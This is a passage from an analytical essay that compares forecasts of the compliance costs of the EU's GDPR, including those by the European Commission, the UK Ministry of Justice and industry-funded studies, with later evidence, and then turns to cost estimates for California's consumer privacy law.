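The count of 8.8 million matters just as much. In a panel of 383 small firms, 36% had a privacy policy on their website and 48% had ever told people how they used their data. The 42% is roughly the midpoint of those two figures. Both measure compliance with the old law, so the staff left out about 12 million businesses that may have been covered by the law but weren't obeying it. At the staff's own prices, each of these would pay about €250 a year to start meeting the old duties and €87 for the new ones. If GDPR's much larger fines made them all comply, they would spend €4.1 billion a year, and the estimated saving would become a cost of about €1.8 billion. A forecaster who assumes full compliance with the old law would count only the €87 for each business.

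The staff also set business-as-usual spending to zero throughout. This raises the estimated new costs, but it raises the estimated savings more, because it implies that no company entering a foreign market would have consulted a lawyer about customer data unless the law required it.

The staff had already revised all of the calculations once, after an opinion from the internal board that reviews the European Commission's impact assessments (European Commission, 2012). The board had asked for more evidence that differing national laws were a problem and commented on the staff's estimates of the administrative burden and of what those differences cost.

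### Costs outside the sum

The €2.3 billion covers only the cost to private companies of providing information to the public or the authorities. The annex excludes all other compliance costs as "beyond the scope of this analysis". Elsewhere in the assessment, the European Commission estimated that large companies would pay €320 million a year for data protection officers, the staff or consultants who check that an organisation follows the law. It did not subtract this cost from the saving.

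It also estimated the cost of a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the privacy risks of a planned use of data, at €14,000 for a small one, €34,500 for a medium one and €149,000 for a large one. It didn't forecast how many assessments companies would have to write. After the €320 million for officers, about 56,000 medium assessments a year, or one for every 157 data controllers, would use up the rest of the saving.

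The staff gave no cost estimate for other duties. They wrote that the right to have one's data deleted would involve costs, that the cost of collecting less data was difficult to quantify, and that spending by public authorities was hard to estimate. They also reasoned that keeping a register of data uses was routine administration and so added no burden. In 2025 the Commission proposed exempting more companies from that duty and estimated that this would save about €66 million a year.

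### Britain forecast a loss

The British government forecast a net cost from the same proposal. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for Evidence on the European Commission's data protection proposals* (2012) drew 143 responses, in which rights groups generally welcomed the law and businesses worried about extra burdens. The ministry's *Government response to Justice Select Committee's opinion* (2013) put the net cost to the UK at £100 million to £360 million a year. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK government*, the main items were data protection officers, privacy assessments, breach reports and demonstrating compliance.

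Information Age's *New EU data rules will cost UK £220m a year, says MoJ* gives the Ministry of Justice's estimates for 2016–17 as a benefit of £150 million and a cost of £370 million. Britain made up about 15% of the EU economy, so its share of the Commission's figures would have been roughly £370 million in savings and £95 million in costs. The ministry's estimates were therefore about £220 million lower for benefits and £275 million higher for costs.

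The cost estimates differ partly because the Ministry of Justice and the Commission expected different numbers of firms to need a data protection officer. The Ministry expected 42,000 small British firms to need one, at a total cost of £30 million to £180 million a year. The Commission had assumed that 0.1% of small data controllers would need one, or about 8,800 firms in the whole EU.

The ministry openly opposed the draft and wanted a more flexible directive instead, so it had a reason to estimate high. But it also seems to have left out the cost of ending the fee for people who ask to see their data, which it calculated at £12 million to £37 million a year for 4,600 businesses. Information Age quotes the ministry as excluding this cost.

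SIRA Consulting estimated the burden on Dutch businesses at €1.13 billion to €1.47 billion, nearly all of it compliance costs that the Commission had excluded from its total.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, doubted all the cost estimates and commissioned the consultancy London Economics to survey 506 businesses. According to the regulator's *Report highlights uncertainty on cost of EU data protection reform*, 82% could not say what they were already spending on data protection, and 87% could not estimate what they would spend under the new law. Any average of future costs from the survey is therefore based on about 66 firms, and a few large organisations pulled the averages up.

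The survey also tested whether businesses understood ten of the proposal's provisions. About 40% misunderstood all ten, and they expected systematically higher extra costs than the rest, according to *General Data Protection Regulation impact on UK businesses*, a summary by the law firm CMS. This is the best evidence in the GDPR debate that companies give high estimates when asked about a law they haven't read. The survey also found that most companies with over 250 employees already had someone working on data protection, which supports the Commission's view that data protection officers would cost large companies little.

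### What industry paid for

*The Impact of the Data Protection Regulation in the E.U.* (Christensen, Colciago and colleagues, 2013), a study funded by Google, estimated that the average small or medium-sized firm would pay €3,000 to €7,200 more a year, or 16–40% of its IT budget. If each of the 8.8 million data controllers in the Commission's figures paid that, the total would be €26 billion to €64 billion a year.

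Christensen and colleagues made some fair criticisms of the Commission, which had assumed that a small firm's data protection officer would work four hours a year. They listed the officer's duties, including training staff and investigating breaches, and arrived at a minimum of 100 hours. That seems much closer to the truth for a firm that does need an officer.

Christensen and colleagues' own inputs are weaker. To estimate the cost of the limits on profiling customers, they used a survey by the British Direct Marketing Association, whose members depend on such profiling. In the survey, 22% of companies put the likely cost at an average of just over £76,000. The association extrapolated this to £47 billion for the British economy, about 127 times the Ministry of Justice's gross cost. Christensen and colleagues then cited the £47 billion as a sign that their own total was realistic, but the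 agreement proves little because their total is partly based on the same survey.

They also assumed that a small firm that processes data suffers 14 data breaches a year, a median from a survey of security incidents. In the Commission's panel, only 7% of small firms said they had ever lost personal data or had it stolen or misused.

A simulation of the whole economy then projected how these costs would affect employment. In property and business services, the sector hit hardest, employment would fall by 0.2–0.6% and the number of competing firms by 3–5%. The lower figures assume that compliance costs half as much as the team had estimated.

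The US Chamber of Commerce commissioned the most alarming forecast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE. Bauer, Erixon and colleagues (2013), in *The Economic Importance of Getting Data Protection Right*, used a model of world trade to test three cases:

| Case | Assumption | Fall in EU GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | American firms that sell services to Europe bear the same compliance costs as European firms | 0.4–0.7% |
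| 2 | The EU also stops accepting the standard contracts and company rules that let firms send data abroad | 0.8–1.3% |
| 3 | Companies must also erase every copy of a person's data on request | 1.5–3.9% |

They left out any savings from harmonised rules, saying their subject was foreign trade. They also included the third case, although they described it as technically impossible to implement.

The first case is hard to reconcile with its own inputs, which come mainly from the Commission and the Ministry of Justice. The ministry's estimate of gross costs, scaled up to the EU, is about €3 billion a year. A 0.4–0.7% fall in GDP is €50–90 billion, 17 to 30 times as much. Bauer and colleagues then subtracted the loss from the EU's forecast growth in both 2013 and 2014, but a permanently higher cost would lower the level of GDP once, not reduce growth every year.

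The estimate for the third case multiplies 82,000 data processors by a cost of £110,000 to £500,000 each. The result, 9 to 41 billion, is given in euros although the inputs are in pounds. The upper figure treats every processor in the EU as a global company.

In a 2013 study for business groups, Deloitte forecast that limits on direct marketing, online advertising, web analytics and credit information would cut EU GDP by €173 billion, about 1.3%, and employment by 2.8 million jobs.

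### What people have counted since 2018

Some of the forecasts can now be checked against data. The Commission expected that extending breach reporting to all sectors would produce 1,000 extra reports a year, but national authorities received 89,271 reports in GDPR's first twelve months. At the forecast cost of €20,000 each, they would have cost about €1.8 billion, equal to most of the promised saving.

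The forecast's price per report was probably far too high, however. Twelve small firms in the Commission's own panel had said what they paid to tell people about a breach, and half had paid less than €500. At €500 a report, the total would be about €45 million. The forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of nearly 90 about the number of breach reports, and by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 90 about their total cost.

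Forecasters also underestimated the number of data protection officers. In 2016 the International Association of Privacy Professionals forecast up to 75,000 positions worldwide. Three years later it estimated that 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered an officer. These figures are not quite comparable, because one consultant can serve dozens of organisations, and Germany had required officers in many firms long before GDPR. But the Commission's assumptions imply that only about 50,000 companies would need an officer, including all the large ones.

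GDPR delivered only part of the promised harmonisation. In its first official review, in 2020, the Commission acknowledged that the rules were still somewhat fragmented because national legislators had made extensive use of the options GDPR left them. For example, the age at which children can consent to online services without a parent ranges from 13 to 16. Companies still need some local legal advice, so they cannot have made the full saving in the first row of the Commission's calculation.

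### Why spending surveys run high

Nobody has a reliable total for what companies spent on GDPR. The most quoted figures come from organizations that sell advice or training. In a PwC survey of 200 executives at larger American companies, 77% planned to spend at least $1 million preparing. The International Association of Privacy Professionals and the consultancy EY estimated that the world's 500 largest companies would spend $7.8 billion, or nearly $16 million each on average.

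Both surveys are ex ante estimates, because companies answered them before the duties began. Both also sampled large companies, which have the most data and can afford consultants. A respondent who is asking the board for money has a reason to name a large budget, and the firm that publishes the survey gains if readers worry that they are spending too little. The budgets can also include overdue work under the 1995 directive, or security software the company would have bought anyway.

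Averages from such surveys generalize poorly to other firms. Suppose that 95 of 100 firms spend €5,000 and five spend €2 million. The average is €104,750, about 21 times what the typical firm spends. Multiplying that average by 8.8 million data controllers would give more than €900 billion.

### Effects on data, profits, apps and investment

Economists have better evidence on how firms behaved. Most of their studies compare the change among firms exposed to GDPR with the change among similar firms elsewhere, so that worldwide trends cancel out.

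Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. European customers cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%, relative to comparable American ones. The team calculated that a 20% rise in the cost of data would produce the same response. For a firm that spends 2% of its budget on data, that rise would increase total costs by 0.4%. The records are more reliable than a survey because they track actual behaviour, but they cover only one provider's customers and don't reveal how much of the deleted data was useful.

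Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, compared companies in 61 countries and 34 industries by how much they sold to Europe. Profits fell by about 8% and sales by about 2% at the exposed companies. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much as the average, while the effect on the largest ones was indistinguishable from zero. An 8% fall would be €4,000 for a small firm with a profit of €50,000, which is within the range that Christensen and colleagues forecast. This only weakly supports the forecast, because the measured falls may also reflect other changes in European trade at the time.

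The largest effect was on apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the arrival of new ones. However, Google was changing its store's rules in the same period, and because most apps were available everywhere, it is hard to find apps for comparison that GDPR could not have affected. Some of the apps that left had few users. The new apps that never appeared are probably the greater loss, because nobody knows in advance which app will become popular.

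Venture capital fell too. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, whose study the Common Sense Institute used for its Colorado figures, found that the number of deals in the EU dropped by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal by 39.6%. These are short-run results from a period when American venture capital was booming, and they may include deals that investors only postponed until the rules were clearer.

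GDPR may have helped the largest technology companies at first. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside companies that supplied advertising, analytics and other technology to more than 27,000 websites. In the week after GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They mostly dropped small ones, so market concentration rose 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers.

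France's data protection authority, CNIL (2025), concluded that researchers could not yet measure GDPR's effects on GDP and growth convincingly, partly because nobody had studied how the effects pass through prices and markets. CNIL enforces the law, so it has little reason to look for a large loss. Decarolis and Firullo's review, *Unlocking growth*, was less favourable, concluding that a decade of European data regulation had delivered mixed results at best. Amazon sponsored the review, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's page introducing it.

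### Which forecasts can be judged

| Forecast | Sponsor | Baseline | Result | What later evidence allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Itself | 27 national laws, obeyed by 42% of firms | Saves €2.3 billion a year | Far too few breach reports, and too much harmonisation; net result probably a cost |
| Ministry of Justice | Itself | Existing British law | Costs Britain £100–360 million a year | Direction probably right; size unknown |
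| Christensen and colleagues | Google | Existing practice, for some duties | €3,000–7,200 a year per small firm | No spending records for typical small firms |
| Bauer and colleagues | US Chamber of Commerce | Existing law, with no savings from harmonisation | GDP 0.4–3.9% lower | Cases 2 and 3 never happened; case 1 is too small to detect in GDP |
| Deloitte | Business groups | Existing use of data in four activities | GDP about 1.3% lower | Priced an early draft; no measurement of the whole economy |

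The Commission's forecast is the easiest to doubt. It predicted gross savings of about €3 billion a year, which would disappear if each of the EU's roughly 43,000 large companies spent an extra €71,000 a year. At the Commission's rate of €50 an hour, that is less than the cost of one full-time employee. Many of these companies already had data protection staff, so they may not have spent that much more. But the total cost would also have to include spending by small firms, public bodies and charities.

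Bauer and colleagues' worst cases can't be tested because the adopted law kept both the standard contracts and the company rules for sending data abroad, and requires only reasonable steps to tell other organisations that someone wants their data erased. Courts later struck down two agreements on transfers to the United States, but the contracts survived. The first case roughly came true, since foreign firms that sell to Europeans must comply. The 0.4% fall in GDP forecast for that case is smaller than the usual error in a forecast of one year's growth, so it could have happened without anyone noticing.

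The legislators also changed many of the rules whose costs the forecasters had estimated. They dropped the requirement that every company with more than 250 employees have a data protection officer, extended the deadline for breach reports from 24 to 72 hours, and raised the maximum fine from 2% to 4% of worldwide turnover.

None of the forecasts included the time the public would spend dealing with the law. Consent notices on websites come partly from an older EU law, but GDPR raised the standard for valid consent. If 350 million people spent one minute a week on these notices, they would lose about 300 million hours a year, worth €3 billion at €10 an hour. That is more than the saving the Commission promised. The forecasts also gave no monetary value for apps that would never be written or for the temporary gain in market share for Google and Facebook.

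Environmental agencies have more often overestimated a rule's total cost than underestimated it. The Commission almost certainly underestimated the cost of GDPR, as it did with REACH by a smaller margin. A law that requires organisational changes may be easier to underestimate because no supplier quotes a price for the work. The Commission had to guess how many hours the new duties would take, and it guessed two to four. Two laws from one institution are thin evidence of a general pattern, and the Commission may just have wanted to present both as affordable.

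The usual ratio of forecast to outcome also doesn't work when a law was forecast to save money but imposed a cost. If the outcome was a cost of €2 billion, the ratio is about −1.1, which is meaningless in an average of ratios. A review that covers such laws would have to compare differences in euros or leave out the least accurate forecasts.

### California's $55 billion

California's first consumer privacy law, which took effect in 2020, is a second case. In 2019 the Berkeley consultancy that later assessed the state's automated-decision rules estimated for the attorney general that businesses would spend up to $55 billion on initial compliance. It assumed that up to 75% of businesses with revenue below $25 million would have to comply, and it expected initial costs to range from $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees to $2 million for one with more than 500.

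There are no later data on what the businesses spent, but the number covered can be checked. In 2024 the consultancy counted 52,326 covered businesses, of which 27,659 had fewer than 100 employees. If each of those smaller businesses had paid $100,000, the 2019 estimate for a firm with 20 to 100 employees, and each of the others had paid the full $2 million, the total would have been $52 billion. That is still less than the forecast, and most of these firms are far too small to have paid as much as this assumes.

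Part of the difference comes from a change in the law. Since 2023 it has applied to firms that handle the data of 100,000 people or households, up from 50,000 people, households or devices. But the 2024 count is probably too high as well, so the 2019 forecast almost certainly greatly overestimated the number of businesses covered, whatever the true cost for each one.

The forecast came out after legislators had passed the law, so it could not affect their vote, but Congress was still debating a national privacy law at the time. That August, ITIF's *The Costs of an Unnecessarily Stringent Federal Data Privacy Law* (2019) put the cost of a federal law modelled on Europe's or California's at about $122 billion a year. Congress has not passed such a law, so that estimate can't be compared with an actual cost.
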